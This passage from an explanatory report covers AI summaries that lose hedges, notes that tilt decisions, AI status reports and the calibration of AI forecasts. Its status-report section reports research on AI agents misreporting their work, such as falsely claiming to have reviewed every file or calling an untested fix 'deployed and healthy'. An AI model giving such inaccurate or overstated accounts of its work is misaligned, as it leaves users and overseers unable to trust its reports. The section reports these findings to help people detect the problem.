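| Chloe says, "I'm not convinced. That's our year end." | (nothing) | Chloe objects that March is the financial year end. |
| Ben offers, "I can probably look at the test results next week." | Action: Ben to approve the test results next week. | Ben will try to look at the test results next week. |
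| Amira ends with, "OK, let's say March for now and come back to it." | (nothing) | No decision yet. March is a working date. |

Each entry in the hasty minutes has some basis in what people said, but they record a proposal as a decision and an offer to look at some results as a promise to approve them. They also omit Chloe's objection. A manager who reads them might reasonably book the contractors for March.

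*Evaluation-as-Search*, a Microsoft study by Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), found both kinds of error in answers based on real transcripts. Three models answered questions about 20 meetings, and another model judged the answers. Of the 1,049 faulty answers, 141 presented a tentative discussion as a settled decision and 109 invented an action item or made one too specific. The largest group, 286, turned vague wording into a confident claim.

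These figures are shares of the errors. The strongest of the three models, GPT-5.2-chat, gave a faulty answer to about 5.2% of the questions, and 8.5% of its errors overstated a decision, so about one answer in 230 did so. For the two older models, the figure was just under one in 50. These rates are hard to convert into a rate for meeting minutes. The system steered its questions towards weak spots, which raises the rates, but many questions had nothing to do with decisions, which lowers them. Answering a specific question also differs from summarizing a whole meeting in 200 words.

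Invented or over-specific action items made up 15.8% of GPT-5.2-chat's faults, compared with 8.3% and 9.9% for the older models. GPT-5.2-chat made fewer mistakes overall, so it didn't necessarily produce more of these items per question. It gave about twice as many faulty answers for informal design meetings as for parliamentary sessions, and most project meetings are probably more like the design meetings.

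### Hedges in speech

Spoken hedges may be easier to lose than written ones. Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, compared the transcripts of 74 long Japanese health videos with summaries by a small model, Qwen2 7B. They counted six conversational hedges, including the Japanese for "might", "I wonder" and "kind of", and five formal ones, such as "it is considered that". Conversational hedges fell from roughly 5% of the words to 0.9%. Formal hedges became more common but made up only 0.5% of the words in the summaries, so they offset very little of the loss.

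The summaries used fewer hedges but also fewer words that express certainty, so they did not simply sound more certain. Technical and institutional terms became more common. Wake and colleagues then asked another model whether each video was medically sound. It judged 5 of the 74 videos sound from the full transcripts and 40 from the summaries, including 32 of the 64 that the team had labelled false or misleading. This increase can't be attributed to missing hedges alone, because the summaries had also lost emotional language and much else that might have led the model to reject a video.

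It is unclear how far these results apply to meetings. Video presenters are trying to persuade an audience, whereas someone in a meeting may say "I wonder" as a polite way to tell the boss that the plan won't work. Some conversational hedges, such as "kind of", are often filler, and minutes are better without them. Qwen2 is also an old model now. The drop will probably also occur in meeting summaries, because any summary turns speech into written prose, but its size may be quite different.

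Copying sentences word for word largely avoided the change in hedging, but in a sample of eight videos, the copied extracts missed 77% of the sentences about health.

### Accurate minutes that tilt a decision

Minutes leave out most of a meeting, even when they preserve every hedge on the points they include. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) tests how the choice of what to keep affects the decision. In its benchmark, CrossProfile, a group discusses three options, and a separate decision maker then uses notes of the discussion to choose one.

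In one task, the members of a hospital panel choosing a scanner supplier hold twelve facts between them. Five support the best supplier, Ostrava. Three of those are in its favour, such as a price about 8% below the other bids, and two count against its rival Hallum, such as the nine days it took to answer urgent repair calls. Another three facts are true but misleading, because two favour Hallum and one counts against Ostrava. The last four are irrelevant, such as a magazine's criticism of Ostrava's logo.

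If each fact in a supplier's favor adds a point and each fact against it subtracts one, Ostrava scores 3 − 1 = 2, Hallum scores 2 − 2 = 0, and the third supplier also scores 0. If the notes keep all three misleading facts, which favor Hallum, but drop three of the five that support Ostrava, Hallum leads Ostrava by one point even though every sentence in the notes is true.

Earlier tests made it hard to tell which facts notes should keep, because they mostly used hidden profiles, tasks in which members can find the right choice only by sharing facts that each holds alone. In HiddenBench, an older hidden-profile benchmark, the facts that everybody knows point to a wrong answer. A note-taker who keeps only the rarest facts therefore does very well, with 88% correct decisions, but this may be due more to the benchmark's design than to the value of rare facts.

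Imel and colleagues separated the two. They wrote 60 cases and varied who knew what. Either all four members knew the supporting facts, or each supporting fact belonged to only one member, and they varied the misleading and irrelevant facts in the same way. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of each case and 480 tasks in total, and the facts and the right answer are the same in all eight versions. In scripted discussions, the members stated every fact they held, so only the note-taking could lose any. The notes had room for about 60% of the full text. These are the shares of correct decisions by two of the models that read them:

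| What the notes kept | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that the fewest members stated | 64.0% | 63.0% |
| Facts that came up first | 61.0% | 61.5% |
| Facts picked at random | 64.5% | 63.4% |
| Facts that a model judged relevant, rarest first | 72.6% | 74.6% |
| A summary by a model told to keep evidence, uncertainty and disagreement | 72.0% | 58.7% |
| Every fact, with no length limit | 73.1% | 72.6% |
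| Nothing | 42.2% | 30.6% |

On average, keeping the rarest facts was no better than picking at random. Its accuracy was 90% to 97% when the supporting facts were private and the misleading ones shared, but only 18% to 40% when this was reversed.

Selecting for relevance did better on average, but in the classic hidden profile it was 20 to 22 points less accurate than keeping the rarest facts. The loss was 23 to 31 points even with perfect relevance labels, because a misleading fact about repair times is just as relevant as a helpful one.

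The models' choices depended on the balance of the facts that remained in the notes. They chose the right option only 10% to 14% of the time when the notes put it two points behind, about 76% of the time when it was two points ahead, and 96% of the time when it led by four or more. Once Imel and colleagues took this lead into account, the rule used to select the facts made no detectable difference.

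The summary in the table most resembles ordinary minutes. Its prompt specified what a careful secretary would want, including conditions, uncertainty and disagreements. With Qwen, the notes were almost as useful as the full list of facts, but with Llama they were worse than a random selection. As with the rewriting prompts in the previous section, requesting the right content does not guarantee that the output will contain it.

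Each line of the notes began with labels for the members who had stated the fact, and the models gave more weight to facts with several labels. In the classic hidden profile, removing the labels from the full list of facts raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points, depending on the model. Shuffling the labels at random helped the two small models almost as much.

Giving more weight to a fact that four people report makes sense if they found it independently. In these tasks, though, they had all received the same fact, as four directors might quote the same page of a board paper. The labels also sometimes helped. Removing them made Qwen 10.6 points less accurate when the widely known facts were the useful ones.

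All the decision makers were language models, and two of the four were small and fairly old. Psychologists have found that facts known to more members also carry more weight in human groups, so people might react to the names in a similar way, but Imel and colleagues did not test this. Their right answers also depend on counting every relevant fact equally. This makes the answers clear, but a real hospital's board would have to argue about the weights, and might decide that one slow repair matters more than a low price.

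Better notes can't help if nobody mentions the important facts. When the models held free discussions instead of scripted ones, each seldom mentioned the facts that only it had, and no note-taking method worked detectably better than another.

### Status reports

People who write status reports are describing their own work, so they may have a motive to make it sound better. This makes human-written reports an imperfect baseline for judging AI assistants. Psychologists call the reluctance to pass on bad news the "mum effect", and project staff have extra reason to withhold it when they caused a delay themselves. If each layer of management softens the news a little, the board can end up hearing that a project in serious trouble has "some challenges".

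The recent evidence on AI comes mostly from agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools and then report what they did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five tasks that required reading many files. One was to turn a software team's list of outstanding work into a planning brief, similar to an ordinary management report. The researchers asked the agents to explain how much they had covered and checked the answers against a log of what each agent had opened.

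In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though reading a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as read. It falsely claimed a full review in 52.8% of these incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%. This means it gave a misleading account of its work in about 55% of all runs. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading account ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

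A reader of such a report would also miss real problems. The researchers planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 77%, but their readers at least knew the files needed another review.

These rates are probably higher than in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also tested having an agent delegate parts of the job to other agents. The agents then covered more files, but 83% to 100% of the reports on incomplete reviews, depending on the model, did not disclose that the review was incomplete.

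Reports from real use contain fewer problems, but still many. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) checked 435 reports that agents had written for software developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. It also examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. For example, one agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested the previous version.

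Much of this was unjustified certainty about real work rather than invention. In one case, a helper agent suggested that a software component might not be receiving sound. The main agent then stated in its final report that the component "doesn't carry audio data", although nobody had isolated the cause. This is the same kind of uncertainty absorption as in the Iraq estimate, but between two agents instead of analysts and managers.

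Admissions of failure seem to be more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested whether agents can build other agents and compared the builders' final reports with records of the work. The records contradicted nine of the reports that claimed the job was complete, but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but a project manager with limited time should probably check the "done" items first.

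Neither Smyth and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues had people do the same jobs and report on them, so their figures can't show whether agents are worse than project staff at reporting. The figures also cover only agents' reports on their own work, whereas the writer of a monthly board report usually combines accounts from several teams. A model that does this could soften the bad news further or detect that two teams disagree. Measuring this would require both people and models to report on the same set of projects, whose true state is known.

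AI can also help check reports. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the agents' reports and work records and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. It caught 60% of those the researchers had identified. With a procedure that compared each claim with the records and looked for the common types of error, it caught 87% and raised fewer false alarms. But it needed a detailed log of the work, which few project boards have for their human staff.

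## How well AI forecasts state their own uncertainty

A group can check a status report against records of past work, but it usually has to make its decision before it can check a forecast against the outcome. Until the outcome is known, the best evidence on whether to believe a forecaster's stated uncertainty is how that forecaster's earlier forecasts turned out.

A forecast usually gives either a probability for an event, such as a 70% chance that a supplier will deliver by 1 March, or a range for a quantity, such as an 80% prediction interval of £90,000 to £110,000 for the cost of a project. The best AI systems now estimate probabilities about as well as the best human forecasters, at least on the questions in public tests, but their ranges have been too narrow in every test so far.

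### Scoring a probability and a range

The Brier score of a single forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many forecasts, and lower is better.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
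| 0.7 | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |

Raising a forecast from 0.7 to 0.9 improves its Brier score by 0.08 when the event happens and worsens it by 0.32 when it doesn't. If events of some kind happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who gives each of them 0.7 will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who gives each 0.9 will average 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as someone who answers 50% to everything. Forecasters therefore get their best expected score by stating what they actually believe. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper".

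The simplest measure for ranges is coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value. If five of a team's ten 80% intervals contain the true value, its coverage is 50%, not the 80% it claimed. This could be bad luck, but a well-calibrated forecaster would do this badly only about 3% of the time if the ten outcomes were independent. If all ten projects were waiting for the same late supplier, the outcomes would not be independent, and the record would be closer to one case than to ten.

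Coverage alone is easy to game, because a range of £0 to £1 billion will nearly always contain the cost. The interval score, where lower is better, is the width of the range plus a penalty if the true value falls outside it. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance between the true value and the nearest end of the range. If the project with the range of £90,000 to £110,000 costs £125,000, the score is 20,000 + 10 × 15,000 = 170,000. A range of £70,000 to £130,000 would score 60,000. If the project cost £100,000 instead, the wider range would still score 60,000, but the narrow one would score 20,000.

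### AI systems against superforecasters

Most of the evidence on probabilities comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test in which AI systems forecast future events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people who have forecast unusually accurately in the past. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and uses one model to combine the forecasts of several others.

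The comparison between Cassi's system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning a gap this large would arise by chance about 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. A test that finds no difference doesn't prove there is none, and the Forecasting Research Institute notes that its results fit parity better than AI superiority.

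Half of the questions come from time series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the institute considers these a better test of human-like judgment because many concern one-off events. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recalculated the scores on these market questions from the published forecasts, subtracting the market price's Brier score from each. Cassi's system scored −0.0220 (95% interval −0.0403 to −0.0055) and the median superforecaster forecast scored −0.0173 (−0.0354 to −0.0016). Both were therefore slightly more accurate than the market, and the gap between them was much smaller than the width of either interval.

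### Objections to the comparison

The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving and have answered later questions. ForecastBench adjusts the scores for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) argues that this still compares improving systems with a fixed human baseline. It adds that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the comparison, but it is right about the old baseline. The institute itself warns that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

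The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by having its professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions during the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin statistically indistinguishable from a tie (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. People still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked people and bots individually.

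Good Judgment's other main complaint is that the models may be copying. ForecastBench includes the market price in its prompts, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A system that repeats the price will look well informed without having worked anything out. Dominus therefore calculated how a pure copier would score on the benchmark's 0-to-100 index, where higher is better:

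| Forecaster, market questions | Index score |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |
| Median superforecaster forecast | 75.6 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| The institute's own test models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The same models, without the price | 51.5 |
| Answering 50% every time | 50.0 |

The complaint is justified for most of the field. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, so they would have done better by repeating its price. But copying the market price can't by itself explain the score of Cassi's system, and the superforecasters saw the same prices. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

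One superforecaster pointed out in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that, with enough attempts, one of the many AI systems entered will eventually beat the human score by luck. After Dominus corrected for all 527 tests, no entry, including the superforecasters', had demonstrably beaten the market.

Tests on past events have a different weakness. The model may find leaked answers online. For example, a search for Google's share price as of July 2024 may return an article updated in December. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that scored 0.1076 on past ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.1110 for superforecasters. They estimated that about 1.65% of its search results revealed information about the future. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's own analyses and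 other research, cautions against trusting claims of parity from tests like this, although it describes Bridgewater's as the most careful. Leaked answers can't affect the current ForecastBench scores because, as the research group Epoch AI notes, the outcomes are unknown when the models answer.

The objection that the questions are too easy or too far from real decisions is harder to answer. Good Judgment points to "market questions" such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, which anyone with climate data can estimate. Dominus found that about half the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so the forecasters were often confirming what everybody expected. On a harder set of questions about politics, economics and technology, drawn from heavily traded prediction markets, Bridgewater's system scored 0.1258, worse than the market's 0.1106.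 But averaging the system's forecasts with the market's did better than the market alone, so the system's forecasts contained information that the market's lacked.

Overall, the evidence, which comes mostly from specialised systems, suggests that the best AI systems roughly match the best human forecasters on public, clearly worded yes-or-no questions. General models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

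### Accuracy is not calibration

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated while knowing almost nothing about individual events. If 40% of a company's bids succeed, a forecaster who gives every bid a 40% chance is well calibrated but can't help the company choose which bids to pursue. To get a good Brier score, a forecaster also has to tell the likely events from the unlikely ones.

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) measures calibration and ranking ability separately. A calibration error of 0.104 means the stated probabilities were off by about ten percentage points on average. Ranking ability is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

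| | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.958 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, as stated | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.723 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a statistical correction | 0.129 | 0.034 | 0.723 |

After the correction, the model was better calibrated than the human baseline, but its Brier score, where lower is better, was still more than twice as high. The correction moves all the probabilities along one curve without changing their order, so it did not make the model better at telling which events would happen. A team that hears its assistant is "well calibrated" should also ask how its forecasts compare with quoting the usual rate for such events.

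Models that make similar predictions can differ in calibration. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four AI agents forecast the tournament's 104 matches. They predicted much the same results and none beat the betting market, but their calibration differed sharply. If this holds elsewhere, a team that changes models might get the same advice but need to interpret the percentages quite differently.

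A model's stated probability may not be its best estimate. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes research in which simple statistical tools, trained to read probabilities from the internal activity of open models, gave better-calibrated forecasts than the models wrote down. The same research found that many forecasts were largely settled before the model had written any reasoning. The argument beneath a forecast, however persuasive, may therefore have had little effect on the number, and a board shouldn't treat it as extra evidence.

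### Too cautious or too confident?

Language models often remove hedges from other people's text, but Alur and colleagues found that the models hedge too much in their own forecasts. When an event's true probability was about 85%, a model might answer 60%. Even when the outcome was certain, a model often gave 95% because something unexpected might happen. Changing the prompt hardly helped. Alur and colleagues suspect the caution comes from training on human feedback, but they did not test this.

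They corrected it with Platt scaling, a standard way to stretch or shrink probabilities. Their version multiplies the logarithm of the odds by √3 (about 1.73) and converts the result back to a probability. For a forecast of 70%, the odds are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, with a logarithm of 0.85. Multiplying by 1.73 gives 1.47, which corresponds to a probability of 81%. A forecast of 60% becomes 67%, 90% becomes 98%, and 50% stays the same.

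On the ForecastBench questions, this correction improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The superforecasters scored 0.1110, so the system needed the correction to do slightly better than they did. The same correction can improve people's forecasts too, so for a fair comparison Alur and colleagues also corrected the superforecasters' answers, using the multiplier that worked best for them. The AI system still scored better. The correction makes the score worse when a forecast is on the wrong side of 50%. For example, if an event doesn't happen, moving its forecast from 70% to 81% raises the score from 0.49 to 0.66.

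Other research finds the opposite bias, overconfidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five models 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. When the models stated more than 90% confidence, 15% to 32% of their answers were wrong, depending on the model. A well-calibrated forecaster would have been wrong less than 10% of the time.

Nel also concludes, mainly from GPT-5.2's results, that extra reasoning makes calibration much worse, but this is doubtful. GPT-5.2 was supposed to give the probability that the answer was "yes", and it gave a figure above 50% for 299 of the 300 questions. Only 40% of the questions resolved as "yes", yet it answered 65% of them correctly, so it must often have answered "no" and then given its confidence in that answer. Scoring those figures as probabilities of "yes" would make its calibration look far worse than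 it was.

The two findings on direction may both be right. Bridgewater's system searched the news and combined about ten separate forecasts, and averaging tends to pull forecasts towards the middle. Nel's models answered once, from a question and a short description, so they had less basis for a confident answer. Whatever the reason, no single correction will suit every assistant, because pushing an overconfident model's forecasts further from the middle would make them worse.

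A correction also works best when it is fitted to similar questions. When Alur and colleagues fitted theirs to other ForecastBench questions, the score was 0.1071, better than the 0.1104 they got by fitting it to a different collection. In Metaculus's tournaments, Platt scaling improved the bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 on average, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. That is a useful gain for a calculation that fits in one spreadsheet cell, but it requires a record of past forecasts and their outcomes.

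### Ranges that are too narrow

Three studies asked models for ranges and counted how many contained the correct value. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) used 1,000 questions about quantities in the news, such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage, and let the models search older articles. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a set of rough estimation problems from school science competitions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Answers only have to be correct to the nearest power of ten. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o ten years of a share's monthly returns and asked about the next month's return.

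| Study | Model | Stated probability | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 79.1% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 90% | 75.3% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 73.6% |
| | DeepSeek v3.2 | 90% | 61.5% |
| Epstein and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 90% | 63% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 95% | 59% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 99% | 64% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o | 80% | 69% |

A forecaster's 90% intervals should miss the true value one time in ten. Of the eleven models in QuantSightBench, the best was Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose intervals missed about two times in ten. DeepSeek v3.2's missed nearly four times in ten. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, and developers have released stronger models since, so the best current models may have closed some of the gap.

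The true rates could also be a little worse than these. One sample question in QuantSightBench is about how much climate finance developed countries had agreed to provide each year by 2035, a figure governments had already settled in November 2024. Questions like this are easier than real forecasts, and if there are many, they will have raised the models' coverage.

The models gave wider ranges where their estimates were further off, but not wide enough. Most models' ranges covered more than 80% of the true values between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000, which matters to anyone who wants a range for a budget. Coverage was also about 86% when a model searched once and 65% when it searched five times. The extra searching probably didn't cause the drop, since models search more on hard questions, but a range given after many searches may still need to be widened.

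Coverage was substantially lower when the prompt didn't specify a probability for the range. In Qin and Andriushchenko's tests, it fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. People who ask an assistant casually will often get a range without a stated probability. For example, GPT-5.1 answered a question about Montreal's population in 2027 with a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million. Nobody can score that range without knowing how likely it was meant to be to contain the true figure.

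Asking a model for a range with a higher stated probability does not reliably make the range more likely to contain the true answer. In FermiEval, GPT-4o mini's coverage hardly changed as the stated probability rose from 90% to 99%, so the chance of a miss was about 36% when the stated chance was 1%. Epstein and colleagues propose that a model behaves as if it draws on only part of the distribution it has worked out and ignores the extremes. This would explain why coverage stops rising, but it remains a hypothesis, and the models in the experiment were small and are now old. The newer models in QuantSightBench did widen their ranges at higher stated probabilities, but the gap between stated and actual coverage still grew as the target rose from 80% to 95%.

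Longer reasoning helped some models. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% with low reasoning effort to 73% with high effort, while GPT-5.1 did no better with high effort than with low.

### Optimistic as well as too sure

Widening a forecast's range doesn't help enough if its centre is in the wrong place. Chen and colleagues chose 500 cases at random from the US stock market between 1926 and 2023, and removed the companies' names so that GPT-4o could not recall the outcomes. GPT-4o forecast an average return of 2.0% for the following month, compared with an average of 1.38% in the history it was given and 1.12% in the month that followed.

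GPT-4o also underestimated how often a share does extremely well. If its 80% intervals had been accurate, 10% of returns would have fallen below them and 10% above. In fact, 11% fell below and 19% above. Its forecasts could be optimistic on average and still miss many large gains because share returns are lopsided, with a few huge gains, and the forecasts seem to have been less so.

The most useful comparison for a finance team is with a method that needs no AI. Chen and colleagues used the 10th and 90th percentiles of each share's past returns as the ends of a range. These ranges contained the true return 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the ranges the model produced from the same figures.

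When GPT-4o ranked shares by expected performance, it relied too heavily on the latest returns, even though shares in that data tended to fall back after rising. Telling it to reason step by step or avoid known biases did not eliminate this error. The best prompt, which had the model first reflect on research about the error, reduced it by about 30%.

Human forecasts are not a better standard. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4o avoided the extreme miscalibration that earlier surveys found in chief financial officers' stock market forecasts. QuantSightBench has no human scores, so nobody knows how a department head or an outside consultant would have done on the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions about ranges to ForecastBench in autumn 2026, which could eventually allow a comparison with superforecasters.

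### What a team can do with a forecast

Most teams have no superforecaster, so their usual alternative to an AI forecast is a remark such as "we feel fairly good about March", which nobody can score or use to work out whether spare stock is worth buying. If a model gives a 70% chance of delivery by 1 March, a member can at least object that 70% is too high, and the team can find out over time whether such figures are reliable.

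The model's forecast may also be better than an average person's. On the ForecastBench questions from July 2024, the median answers from a survey of the public scored 0.1451 (lower is better), compared with 0.1221 for o3, an OpenAI model now well out of date. This doesn't show that a model would beat a project team on the team's own work, because the team may have information that nobody has given the model, such as that its lead engineer is about to resign.

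How well a model forecasts depends heavily on the information it has. The institute's test models scored barely better than answering 50% to every question when they had neither a market price nor a way to search for news. A company's internal questions never have a market price, but Alur and colleagues found that good search can make up for the lack of one. On 76 questions from prediction markets, their model scored 0.116 with neither search nor price and 0.085 with search alone, which was better than the market price itself (0.096). A project team could do the equivalent by giving the assistant the risk register, the supplier's delivery record and the dissenting emails along with the question.

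Asking a model the same question more than once also helps. Alur and colleagues found that single runs were erratic and that the average of several was clearly more accurate, with most of the gain coming from the first five. If five runs give 35%, 50%, 60%, 75% and 80%, the average is 60%, but the spread is also worth reporting to the team. Asking a model to pick the best of ten forecasts did hardly better than using one at random.

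Many questions that teams care about are conditional, such as whether a project will finish on time if the company hires a contractor. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought that the systems had improved but were still behind superforecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast may not answer the team's question. Projects that hire contractors may finish late more often because troubled projects are the ones that need them, so the forecast wouldn't show whether hiring one would delay this project.

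A team that asks an assistant for a range can sensibly start by stating the probability the range should cover, then comparing the answer with the spread of its own past results. If the assistant's 80% range for a software project is a delay of two to four weeks, but the team's last ten projects were between one and fifteen weeks late, the team should ask why this project would be so much more predictable.

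A team with records can also correct the ranges. Epstein and colleagues did this with conformal prediction, which uses past misses to set how much to widen a range. It brought coverage close to the stated level for all the main models they tested. Suppose a team has 80% cost ranges from an assistant for 19 finished projects. For each project, it records how far the actual cost fell outside the range. If the cost fell inside, it records the distance to the nearer end as a negative number. It then sorts the numbers from lowest to highest and takes the sixteenth, since 0.8 × (19 + 1) = 16. If that number is £12,000, the team adds £12,000 to each side of the next range, so £90,000 to £110,000 becomes £78,000 to £122,000.

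Ranges corrected in this way will contain the true cost at least 80% of the time on average, however poor the assistant's original ranges were, as long as the new project is like the old ones. A project ten times the size of any earlier one would not meet this condition. The method needs at least 9 finished projects for a 90% range and 99 for a 99% range. Few project teams will have 99 comparable projects, so they should be wary of any assistant that offers them a 99% range.

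## Turning numbers into words such as "likely", and back

A forecast of 65% often reaches the board as "likely". The assistant may choose the word, or a manager may substitute it because percentages look fussy in prose. Board members then have to turn the word back into a rough number to judge whether a precaution is worth taking, and they may settle on different numbers.

### Why reports use words

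*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which people tended to prefer to give estimates in words and receive them in numbers. Giving them in words is understandable, because people can rarely work out an exact probability and a word doesn't imply that they have. In medicine and intelligence analysis, where a misunderstanding can do more damage, people are more willing to give numbers.

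Words for probability are imprecise. People use "possible" for anything from 17% to 89%, and they hedge more when they speak to someone senior and when the consequences are serious. A manager who tells the chief executive that a delay is "possible" may think it almost certain but want to be polite. Context affects readers too. They took "possible" to mean a higher chance of deafness than of insomnia, even when the two conditions were equally common.

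### "A serious possibility"

Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* describes the best-known misunderstanding of this kind, from his time on the board that oversaw the US intelligence agencies' joint estimates. In March 1951, the board issued an estimate concluding that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility".

A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who had read the phrase as much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. They had all approved the sentence without noticing that they disagreed about how likely an invasion was.

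Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give such phrases fixed meanings. They first attached odds to eleven phrases, but gave this up because the evidence behind most estimates couldn't support such fine distinctions. Their second chart had five bands, with "probable" at 75%, give or take about 12 points. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision, and that many readers would ignore them. Kent accepted the second point with regret and dropped the idea of an agreed vocabulary.

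Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. The analysts agreed fairly closely on "likely". Their most common answer was 70%, and 83% of them were within ten points of it. Answers for "serious possibility" ranged from about 25% to 95%. Policy officers also read some of the stronger phrases lower than the analysts did. Their most common figure for "highly likely" was 80%, against 90% among analysts, so a reader could take a phrase to mean ten points less than the writer intended, even when each group largely agreed on its meaning.

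Kent hoped that readers would take "we judge", the phrase that editors later cut from the Iraq white paper, to mean "probably". Wark's survey gives little reason to think they would have. Only 55% of analysts were within ten points of the most common answer for "believe", a similar term, though the survey didn't cover "we judge" itself.

### The scale in ICD 203

US intelligence agencies now have an official scale. It is in directive ICD 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Analysts who express a likelihood must use one of two sets of terms:

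| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The directive separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgment, and prohibits stating both in one sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" would break the rule. An analyst with excellent sources and one with hardly any might both estimate 30%, and readers should be able to tell these cases apart.

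The scale has two practical weaknesses. Analysts must use its terms but don't have to print the percentages, so a reader who has never seen the table gains little. Analysts also may not follow the scale. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used it, though this is one person's recollection. The analyst proposes four wider bands instead of seven, and Kent also found that his first chart had too many bands.

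### How models interpret the words

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what probability each of eleven expressions stood for, from "impossible" to "certain". They asked about each expression ten times and compared the answers with average human readings from 20 older studies.

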